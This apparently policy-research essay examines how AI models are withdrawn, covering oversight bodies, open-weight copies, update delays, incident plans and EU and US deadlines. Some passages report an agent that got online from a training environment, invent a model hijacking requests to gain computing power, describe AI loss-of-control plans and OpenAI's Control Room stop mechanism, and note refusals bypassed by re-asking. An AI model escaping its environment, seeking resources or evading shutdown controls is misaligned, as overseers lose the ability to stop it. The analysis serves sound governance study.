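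### Who has the authority to stop a model

OpenAI has published more about its board's power to block a release than about who can switch off a model outside working hours. Its Safety and Security Committee, which the computer scientist Zico Kolter chairs, can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if a model meets the company's own risk limits. The quoted wording comes from the Delaware attorney general's October 2025 conditions for OpenAI's corporate restructuring, reproduced in WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*.

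The committee also oversees deployment, so it could probably demand changes to a model already in use. Kolter told the Associated Press that its concerns cover the whole range of safety issues, and Fortune (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that harms people's mental health. GPT-4o would fit that description. But when Altman announced the model's return in August 2025, his posts mentioned users' feedback and future usage, not a committee decision. A four-person committee is also better suited to problems that last for months than to ones engineers must resolve within an hour.

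Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the board of its for-profit company must consider only the company's mission in safety and security decisions, and not shareholders' financial interests. In the invented example, if $6,000 of the $10,000 hourly cost of withdrawal is lost revenue, directors who left that out would withdraw the model if *p* exceeded 8%, instead of 20%. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has scrutinised the restructuring, considers this duty the most important of the 20 concessions that the two states obtained. The duty's effect depends on how directors interpret the mission, since they could argue that OpenAI needs revenue to pursue it.

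Anthropic's main published policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, so it would not ordinarily cover a hidden restriction or a decline in coding quality. In April 2026 Anthropic gave new powers under the policy to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the company's directors. The Trust can request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers, and it receives regular briefings (Anthropic, 2026). These powers could help the Trust discover a danger, but none of them lets it switch off a model.

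Earlier versions of the policy were firmer. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic replaced the last of these versions in February 2026.

Top leaders made the most visible decisions. Altman announced GPT-4o's return, Adams defended the MyCity bot, and Mamdani ended it. Meta commented only as a company and did not say who ordered its feature's removal.

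### Commercial pressure, reputation and liability

Commercial pressure can delay a withdrawal because the company loses revenue immediately, while much of the harm falls on other people. GPT-4o's return is the best evidence for this among the four cases. Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, links the decision to customers leaving, and OpenAI restored the model only for paying users. Keeping an extra model for everyone would have needed more computing power, so the restriction doesn't prove that revenue was the main motive. But people involved in training GPT-4o told the Journal that staff credited it with large increases in daily users, so OpenAI had a reason to take the model's fans seriously.

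Anthropic gave competition as a reason for dropping its promise to pause. According to Semafor, an executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". This is good evidence that competition weakens promises made in advance, but weaker evidence that it delays corrections to deployed models, since Anthropic took only a day to change Fable 5's hidden limit. The wish to launch quickly contributed to that fault but did not noticeably delay the correction.

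Commercial motives don't explain every decision to keep a faulty model running. The MyCity bot had no subscribers to lose, yet it stayed up far longer than the companies' products, and it was shut down partly to save money.

The opposing argument is that a company protects its reputation and avoids lawsuits by acting early. Meta and Anthropic both reversed course within days of a public outcry. Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week before Fable 5's launch, which gave it an extra reason to avoid a long dispute with developers. But both companies could satisfy many critics while keeping the main product online. These cases suggest concern for reputation speeds up corrections that do little harm to the business, but they don't show that it would make a company give up an important model.

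Concern for reputation can also keep a faulty service running. Adams had promised "the best chatbot system on the globe", and closing the bot would have meant admitting failure. Mamdani could close it and blame the previous administration. In August 2025, the loudest users wanted GPT-4o back, so OpenAI could improve its standing with them by restoring it.

Lawsuits are probably a better guide to harm than public anger, because plaintiffs have to show that they were injured. Shortly before GPT-4o's retirement, a California judge consolidated 13 suits against OpenAI over suicides, mental breakdowns and other harm to ChatGPT users. The plaintiffs' lawyers say the suits forced the company to act, and the officials' private comments about harm make that plausible. But OpenAI retired the model only after most users had moved to newer ones, when it had much less to lose. Users' protests had brought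 GPT-4o back within days, much faster than the lawsuits, which took months to have an effect if they contributed at all.

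## Copies, devices and effects that a withdrawal does not reach

OpenAI could retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT because it had never published the model's weights. A developer has less control once people have downloaded a model or have it on their phones. Even a complete shutdown does not remove what the model has already written or undo what it has done.

### WizardLM-2: hours online, years in circulation

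On 15 April 2024, a team at Microsoft Research Asia released WizardLM-2, a family of open-weight models, and deleted it within hours. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024) quotes a report by The Information that Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board has to approve every model before publication. On 16 April the team apologised for having "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, which checks whether a model writes abusive text, in a post reproduced in Android Authority's *Microsoft's oops moment* (2024).

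404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that by the time Microsoft deleted WizardLM-2, several people had already downloaded the weights and uploaded them again to GitHub and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. A few hours is enough time to copy the weights. The largest WizardLM-2 model has 141 billion parameters, which take up 282 GB at two bytes each. A connection of one gigabit per second can download that in about 38 minutes.

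One of those copies was still online in July 2026. Its Hugging Face page, *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, showed 9,808 downloads in the previous month, though one automated program can account for many downloads. The page lists the model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants irrevocable rights to use and share it, so Microsoft may have had little legal basis for demanding the copies back.

Businesses also kept the model running. OctoAI, which ran open-weight models for paying customers, kept offering WizardLM-2, which it had put online just before Microsoft withdrew it. It used the name *mixtral-8x22b-finetuned*, so anyone who searched for services called WizardLM would have missed it. Another host, DeepInfra, was still offering the smallest WizardLM-2 model in 2026 (*WizardLM-2-7B*, 2024).

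OctoAI also arranged a toxicity test, which Microsoft's team had missed. The testing company Vijil gave the model 9,900 provocative prompts and scored it 98.33 out of 100, compared with 89.46 for the model it was built on. OctoAI had a commercial reason to publish a good result, and Microsoft's own test may have been stricter. Still, the copies were probably no more toxic than other models of the time. If the test had gone badly, nobody could have recalled them.

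### Gemma: one door closed

Google did not intend to end all access to Gemma when it removed the model from its AI Studio website in 2025. Gemma is a family of open-weight models, and AI Studio is a site where developers try models out. Senator Marsha Blackburn had complained in a letter that Gemma invented a sexual assault allegation against her and linked to nonexistent news articles. Google announced the removal on 31 October, within hours of the letter's publication, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Removes Gemma Models From AI Studio After GOP Senator's Complaint* (2025).

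Google said that non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions, a use the company had never intended. VentureBeat reported that the model stayed available through the API. If the problem was the wrong audience, removing Gemma from the website was a sensible fix, since few casual users will write a program to reach a model.

Blackburn thought the problem was the model. *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025) describes a second letter, in which she pointed out that Google had not "contained" the model because developers had already built the same weights into hundreds of applications. She demanded that Google shut its models down until it could control them, but Google could only partly meet this demand. Even if it had closed the API as well, the downloaded copies would have kept working.

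A developer in this position can publish a corrected version and ask hosting companies to switch to it. That may reach many users of the largest models, which need more memory than ordinary computers have. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled a month after Fable 5's withdrawal, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 2.8 TB, so most people probably use it through a host. Switching the hosted version does not affect copies of small models that people run on their own laptops.

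### How capable the downloadable models are

The best open-weight models at the end of 2026 are about as capable as the best closed ones were three months earlier. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open model's score on an index that combines many tests and found when a closed model first reached that score. On 3 December the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

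Claude Fable 5 reached the same overall score as Ergo 177 days earlier, on the day Fable 5 launched. The US government had Fable 5 switched off three days later. But anyone could download Ergo, and no government can switch off every copy of it.

Open models lag further behind closed models in cyberattack skill, which was what worried the government, than in overall score. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the gap in cyber skill at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jump in cyber ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

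Open models lag behind closed ones, which gives defenders some time to prepare. Withdrawing a closed model preserves that time only until open models catch up. After that, developers can't rely on monitoring, classifiers or bans, and AISI notes that people who have the weights can often undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a hacking task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

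### Apple's news summaries and the slow spread of updates

A company can also put a model on devices that it doesn't control from hour to hour. In December 2024, iPhones were using AI to condense groups of notifications into one line. Some readers received a summary of BBC alerts that falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, had shot himself. Willison (2024) understood that a model with three billion parameters wrote these summaries on the phone. If so, Apple had no gateway at which to reject the requests.

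The BBC complained that month. Apple did not respond until January, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, and then promised only an update that would make clearer when AI had written a summary. Critics replied that a label was not enough. On 16 January 2025 Apple switched off summaries for news and entertainment apps in a test version of iOS, as Brome's *Apple Pausing AI Notification Summaries for News* (2025) reported the same day. Apple released the change to the public on 27 January with iOS 18.3, according to MacRumors' *Apple Releases iOS 18.3 With Visual Intelligence and Notification Summary Improvements* (2025).

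Willison wrote about the false alert on 14 December, so at least 44 days passed before ordinary users could install the correction. Apple spent about 33 of those days deciding what to do and preparing the change, and 11 testing it. For a chatbot on a company's own servers, the exposure would have ended at about the time testing did, but each iPhone remained exposed until it installed the update.

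Apple deliberately delays automatic iPhone updates. Craig Federighi, its head of software, explained in an email that Apple first offers an update to people who check for it manually. Phones set to update automatically receive it one to four weeks later, once Apple has received feedback (MacRumors' *Apple's Craig Federighi Explains Why iOS Auto-Updates Often Arrive Several Weeks Late* (2022)). When an update fixes a fault, this delay leaves the fault on those phones for longer.

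Other delays depend on the owner. Apple's *Install software updates for iPhone and iPad* explains that automatic installation happens overnight, while the device is locked, charging and connected to Wi-Fi. Some owners turn it off. Employers and schools can delay an update on the devices they manage for up to 90 days.

Figures for a more recent update show that some devices keep the old version for months. According to TelemetryDeck's *iOS Minor Versions Market Share in 2026* (2026), iOS 26.5 was on just under 80% of devices when its successor, 26.6, began to spread in late July 2026. Three months later, at the end of October, 11.62% of devices were still on 26.5, or about one in seven of those that had been using it at its peak. The true share may be higher, because TelemetryDeck (2026) says that its data lean towards technically minded users, who probably update sooner than most.

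Developers can shorten the time a withdrawn feature keeps running on some devices by making the feature check a setting on their server before it runs. They have to build in this check before anything goes wrong, and it doesn't work on a phone that is offline. Apple has a quicker channel that installs urgent security fixes automatically by default, but Apple describes it as a way to deliver security improvements, not to remove features.

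Open-weight models have made slow software updates riskier. When Firefox's makers fix a security flaw, the fix is visible in the browser's public code before users receive it. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. The developer of a closed model could ban customers who did this, but GLM-5.3's developer cannot stop people who run their own copies.

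### Products built on a withdrawn model

Businesses that use a model through an API have no copy to run if it is withdrawn. In *Gemma 3 API not working*, a thread on Google's developer forum, customers describe getting a "not found" error for requests that had worked the day before. The model still appeared on their account pages, and they were unsure whether Google had retired it or something had broken. Requests to the newer Gemma 4 worked.

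A substitute model can cause problems that take longer to notice than an obvious error like this, because every request still gets an answer. Suppose a company's software reads invoices in ten steps, and each step needs the model to reply in an exact format. If the old model got the format right 99.9% of the time at each step, it processed 99% of invoices without a mistake (0.999¹⁰). A substitute that gets it right 98% of the time would process only 82% of them correctly (0.98¹⁰), even if it were more capable in every other way.

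Companies can guard against this by choosing a substitute in advance and testing it on their own typical tasks. They can then rewrite the instructions that need it before they have to switch, and leave off any features the substitute handles badly. When Fable 5 went offline, Notion switched its customers' agents to Opus 4.8 the same evening.

Customers need a separate copy of work they store with the developer. When Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, it did not tell VentureBeat whether customers' existing projects there were safe. VentureBeat advised saving such work before a model disappears.

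Customers can also keep an open-weight model in reserve. AISI points out that no provider can change or retire these models, which makes them hard to correct but useful as a backup. They can also be cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost AISI $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. However, the customer has to find and correct faults that a developer would otherwise handle, so a small firm may avoid a rare, sudden outage but end up with faults that it never notices.

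### Posts, images and code

Switching a model off stops new output but doesn't remove what it has already produced. Some of Tay's tweets and Grok's fake images, for example, stayed online after the companies had acted. The company that runs a site can remove the original post, but not screenshots or copies on other sites. Software that looks for known images may also miss one that somebody has cropped or edited.

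The false news alerts would be even harder to correct. If each phone wrote its own summaries, Apple probably has no list of which readers saw which mistake, so neither Apple nor the BBC could send a correction only to the people affected. A correction sent to all readers would reach many who never saw the false headline.

Faulty code written by a model stays in customers' software after the model is withdrawn, until somebody rewrites it. A crude error, such as the stray Thai words in some of Claude's answers in 2025, usually makes a program fail at once, but code that is merely worse can run for years. Anthropic's routing error in August 2025 at first affected one in 125 requests to one model. Unless Anthropic could identify those requests, a customer would have had to review about 125 pieces of work to find each affected one. Cleaning up therefore depends on records of which model version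 wrote what, and the developer may have deleted its part of those records to protect users' privacy.

### What agents have already done

An agent's completed actions are outside the model altogether. Some are easy to reverse and others can only be made good in part.

| Completed action | Possible clean-up | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted a file | Restore it from a backup | Loss of any work done since the backup |
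| Paid a false invoice | Ask for the money back | The loss, if the recipient refuses |
| Sent a wrong email | Send a correction | Whatever the reader did in the meantime |
| Published a password | Change the password | Anything an intruder copied first |

Delay makes the clean-up harder because people build on the agent's work. Say an agent wrongly halves a shop's prices at 9 a.m. and staff notice at 3 p.m. Returning the database to its 9 a.m. state would correct the prices but also erase six hours of real orders. Staff would have to correct the prices separately, then decide what to do about each customer who had bought at the wrong price. To do this, they would need a log of every change the agent made, stored where the agent could not alter it.

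### Models trained on other models

A withdrawn model's fault can also survive in a different model. Developers often start from another developer's weights or train on text generated by another model. WizardLM-2's developers did both. They started from Mixtral 8x22B, a model by the French company Mistral, and trained it with what they called a fully AI-powered system for producing synthetic data. If Mistral had withdrawn Mixtral because of a dangerous fault, WizardLM-2 might still have had that fault, and so might any model that a third company had trained on WizardLM-2's answers.

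To clean up, a developer would have to find the affected training data, remove it and train again, which can take months for a large model. It can do this with its own models if it has recorded where the data came from, but it can't make other companies do so and may not know which of them used its model's output. The affected text can also be hard to recognise. OpenAI could filter mentions of goblins out of its training data because it knew which words to look for, but no list of words identifies flattery or slightly careless code.

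## Response plans and legal deadlines

A faulty model does more lasting damage the longer it runs, so developers have good reason to plan its withdrawal in advance. O'Brien and colleagues proposed such a plan in 2023, drawing on how companies respond to computer break-ins. They wanted developers to act quickly but gave no time limit. Company policies and laws written since then set many deadlines for reporting incidents but very few for stopping them.

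### The 2023 plan

The plan has four stages. During preparation, the developer decides which events call for a correction, writes down who does what, and trains its operators on the scenarios that are most likely or most damaging. The training also covers unforeseen faults, with general measures of severity and temporary fixes that operators can use while they investigate. During monitoring, staff separate real alarms from false ones. Execution starts with containment, such as closing the account of someone designing a pathogen, and continues with a repair. During recovery, the developer tests the repair, ideally with outsiders, before restoring the service.

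Possible corrections range from blocking a few users to shutting the model down. One option is an allowlist of approved customers who keep their access when everyone else loses it. An emergency service, for example, could keep working while the public is cut off. This fails in one hypothetical case, in which attackers are getting past a model's filters faster than the company can repair them. Managers consider letting approved customers keep access but realise that the attackers could break into those accounts, so they withdraw the model from everyone.

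Customers who can't do without the model need a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. O'Brien and colleagues want contracts to require one in safety-critical work. They also suggest exempting emergency withdrawals from any guarantee of continuous service, because a developer that owes its customers compensation for every hour of downtime may bring a dangerous model back too soon.

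The plan does not specify who should have the power to stop a model, but it gives examples of companies that share similar power widely. Any worker on Toyota's production line can pull a cord to pause work, and Amazon's support staff can take a product off sale when customers report a defect. Some decisions may have to be automatic because people might not have time to confer. In 2012, a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in less than an hour.

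Another invented case gives a timeline for a successful response. Starting at 1 a.m., a model hijacks other users' requests to gain computing power, and about 15% of answers are unrelated to the question. Users see only a tenth of these answers because the rest go to other programs. If all of those users mark the answer as unsatisfactory, the complaint rate is 0.15 × 0.1 = 1.5%, below the 3% that triggers an automatic shutdown. By about 3 a.m., the share of bad answers has doubled, the complaint rate reaches 3%, and the software cuts off everyone except the approved customers. By 5 a.m., staff work out that someone or something has hacked the service. The shift leader then shuts the model down without waiting for the chief executive, who is asleep.

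Most users are exposed to the fault for two hours, and the approved customers for more than four, even with staff on duty all night, a written plan and no dispute about authority. Detection and diagnosis take up almost all of that time.

Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said preparation had played a key role in minimising red tape when the company repaired its Bing chatbot in 2023. This is a little evidence that preparation helps, but it is the company's own view, and nobody can say how long the repair would have taken without the preparation.

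### Newer proposals

Three years later, *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, still described the response to AI incidents as "fragmented and sometimes improvised". It called for exercises and for separate standard playbooks for developers, businesses that use their models, and regulators. It also called for tools that can automatically isolate a faulty system or return it to a version known to be safe.

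*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) comes closer to setting a time limit. It requires detection and intervention to take less time than the AI system needs for any action that matters to safety. The limit therefore depends on what the system does. A person who gets bad medical advice from a chatbot may not act on it until the next day, whereas an agent can delete a database in a second. No withdrawal is fast enough to prevent that deletion, so the rule would force developers to check an agent's dangerous actions before it carries them out.

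The same paper forbids any technical dependency that could prevent a rollback or shutdown. If one appears, the AI system must stop taking actions that matter to safety until its operators can shut it down again. OpenAI's systems would not have met this requirement in December 2024, when an overload kept engineers from reaching the controls they needed for a repair. As a backup, the paper suggests cutting the system's network connection, cancelling its passwords or turning off the servers.

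Another plan, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), covers systems that no longer obey their developer at all. Responders would first target the infrastructure the system needs to run and spread. At this stage, they would only have to stop the system from operating freely, not destroy it. This goes well beyond withdrawing a product, but it would matter if a model had copied itself to computers its developer doesn't control.

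### What developers have promised

OpenAI's main public statement on incidents is in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with laws in California and the EU. The company keeps an internal incident response plan, and its response teams can "mitigate and contain" an incident while they look for the cause. Reports may come from automatic monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. OpenAI promises to report incidents to the authorities "within the required deadlines", but it sets no time limit for containing them. The framework doesn't mention drills or name anyone who can order a withdrawal.

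OpenAI has published more than it used to. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found no information about how OpenAI reported serious incidents. It found that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but it was unclear how the agreement worked in practice.

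The framework is aimed at catastrophes, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage. The flattering version of GPT-4o would probably have fallen outside it. OpenAI's internal plan covers a wider range of incidents but isn't public. Its older policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework*, deals mainly with the safeguards a model needs before release. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting that policy in August 2026.

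Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether a model's risks are acceptable and on any plans to deploy it. The policy's deadlines are all for documents. For example, Anthropic has to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model is much riskier than earlier ones. The policy sets no deadline for withdrawing a model. In cases that its commitments don't cover, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment".

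An earlier and more practical plan, from October 2024, describes how Anthropic would respond to a new jailbreak. Staff would start on a repair and, if they could not finish it immediately, change the model's prompt to reinforce its safety rules in the meantime. They would then retrain the classifiers and test them against the new technique. Anthropic called the description non-binding and gave no timeframes. Its separate compliance framework for California's law also covers the response to safety incidents.

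METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with safety policies, including Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. The versions these three published in 2025 focus on the decision to release a model. Google DeepMind's policy requires a governance body to approve the safety case for a model with dangerous capabilities before general release. Meta's policy keeps a high-risk model inside the company until staff have reduced the risk. xAI's policy is the most explicit about withdrawal. It allows, but does not require, the company to temporarily shut down a system if leaving it running would make a catastrophe materially more likely. None of the three policies sets a time limit for withdrawing a model.

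None of these documents reports a drill in withdrawing a public model. The closest is OpenAI's promise, after the 2024 outage, to rehearse replacing a whole cluster of servers. That would test some of the same equipment, but not how managers decide that a chatbot's behaviour is bad enough to withdraw the model.

### Thirty-five seconds for research models

In November 2026, OpenAI announced Control Room, a system that tracks models during training and testing. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output on the company's research computers within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

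A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains the method. Each research job has an identification number that staff or monitoring software can mark as stopped. When the job next asks a model for output, the server checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it does not. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because servers keep a temporary copy of the permissions. OpenAI is trying to remove this delay.

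The 35 seconds cover only the time it takes to carry out a stop order. Two months earlier, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reported that an agent had reached the internet from a training environment and run for two and a half hours. If most of that time passed before anyone ordered a stop, Control Room would have shortened the episode very little. Even 35 seconds may be too long for some agents, since one that issues a command every two seconds could issue 17 more in that time.

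OpenAI says its public services are more centralised and already have ways to take a model down in an emergency, but it has not said how long that would take.

### The law in December 2026

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers, before training a large model, to build in the ability to shut it down "promptly". They would also have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

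Its successor, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and focuses on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. They have 15 days from discovery to report an incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A developer could therefore meet the 15-day deadline even if it left a dangerous model running for two weeks before reporting it.

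SB 53 could make a withdrawal time binding if a developer chose to include one in its framework. As Anthropic noted when it endorsed the bill, companies face fines for breaking the commitments in their own frameworks. The risk of a fine also gives them a reason to leave specific times out.

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law. The main remaining difference is the deadline for disclosing an incident, which will be 72 hours in New York, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

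The reports will contain little information about how fast a developer responded. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists what they must include: the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The list doesn't include when staff learned of the fault or when they stopped it. New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the act, so it may be able to ask for both times. Reporting them would take developers almost no effort and would give regulators a record that no public database now contains. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, the act gives users no private right of action, so those harmed by a slow response can't sue under it.

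European law goes further by letting officials order a withdrawal. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and for general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Under Article 20, a company that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules must "immediately" correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. This duty was supposed to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it until December 2027 for most such systems. An ordinary chatbot is usually not high-risk, so the duty would not have covered most of the faults in GPT-4o, Grok or Claude.

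The European Commission has had the power to enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Article 93 allows it to request that a developer reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can first hold talks with the developer, which may offer commitments instead. The Commission can fine a developer that fails to comply up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 93 sets no fixed deadline for complying.

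The act does set a limit when a national authority finds that an AI system is dangerous and breaks the rules. The authority can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within a period it chooses, up to 15 working days. OpenAI's sycophancy episode, from the first faulty answer to the end of the rollback, took less than a third of that maximum.

The EU also has a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can follow to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The code's deadline for a first report depends on the harm and runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

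| Rule | Deadline for reporting | Deadline for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if death is imminent | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | None |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | None |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Set by separate rules | "Immediately", once the duty applies |
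| EU AI Act, order from a national authority | Not relevant | At most 15 working days |
| EU AI Act, Commission request about a general-purpose model | Not relevant | No fixed number of days |

A short reporting deadline may speed up a correction, because managers would rather tell a regulator that the fault is fixed. It could also slow the correction if the same few engineers have to write the report and repair the model. According to Stan, US lawmakers have been pushing for AI "kill switches", which would bring back the idea behind SB 1047.

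### The case for a tested withdrawal time

A regulator could require developers to show that they can stop serving any model within, say, 30 minutes of an order from an authorised manager. This execution time is the easiest part of a response to regulate, because a developer can measure it without waiting for a real fault. The developer could practise by withdrawing an old model with few users, or a new one from a small share of traffic.

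The strongest reason to test is that controls can fail in unexpected ways, as OpenAI's did in the 2024 outage. A drill on a busy day might show that a cloud partner needs a phone call, or that only one person knows how to write the rule that rejects requests. Publishing the results would also help outsiders judge how much of a real delay, such as the one in withdrawing Claude Fable 5, had technical causes.

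Drills are better at exposing such problems than at proving that there are none. Suppose a developer holds a drill every three months for three years, and all twelve succeed. If the true failure rate were 22%, the chance of twelve successes in a row would still be about 5% (0.78¹²). The drills would rule out only a failure rate much above one in five, which is a low standard for an emergency control.

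O'Brien and colleagues worry that a cautious developer will lose customers to rivals who leave their models running. Making the test a legal duty for every large developer would at least mean that those rivals also bear the cost of preparing. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that companies pool the losses from a forced withdrawal, as shipowners do through mutual insurance clubs, with rules to keep out members who take no precautions.

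### Needless shutdowns, abuse and dependent users

Developers may shut down a model too often if doing so is easy. If software checks a service once a minute and wrongly stops it once in 100,000 checks, it will cause about five needless shutdowns a year. Developers can reduce these by letting software impose only mild restrictions and leaving full withdrawal to a person. The risk of needless shutdowns is a weaker argument against a required withdrawal time than against a rule on when to withdraw, since a 30-minute limit would start only after somebody had decided to withdraw the model. Still, managers who know they can switch a model off easily may do so on weaker evidence.

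A faster switch would also speed up shutdowns that should not have been ordered. A government could use the switch to punish a company or silence a service it dislikes. In June 2026, a faster switch would have cut users off from Fable 5 sooner, whether or not the US order was lawful. A law could require written reasons and a quick independent review, but officials who believe an attack is under way will want the review to come afterwards.

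Outsiders could also attack the switch. Control Room refuses every request if it breaks down or someone tampers with it, so a rogue model can't escape control by disabling it. On a public service with the same design, an attacker could shut down every model at once by knocking out the controller. Allowing requests to continue during a failure would protect the service but would leave the developer unable to stop a model when it most needs to. OpenAI's choice is easy to defend for research models, where an interruption mostly wastes staff time, but it is much less obviously right for a model that hospitals rely on.

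The most serious objection to withdrawing a model is the harm to people who depend on it, which grows with the number of those people. O'Brien and colleagues point out that Tay and Galactica were withdrawn before anyone had built much on them. They accept that withdrawing a more widely used model could cause deaths in some industries. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, therefore recommends that operators plan for manual work, coordination with suppliers and continued service while they deal with a fault.

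A withdrawal test would have to include those operators. A developer might switch off a model in ten minutes during a drill and count it as a success, even though a hospital using the model needed two hours to move its staff to paper forms. O'Brien and colleagues add that some uses, such as deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon, are too dangerous for any fallback to make safe. They suggest that it may be better to limit the model's role in those uses from the start.
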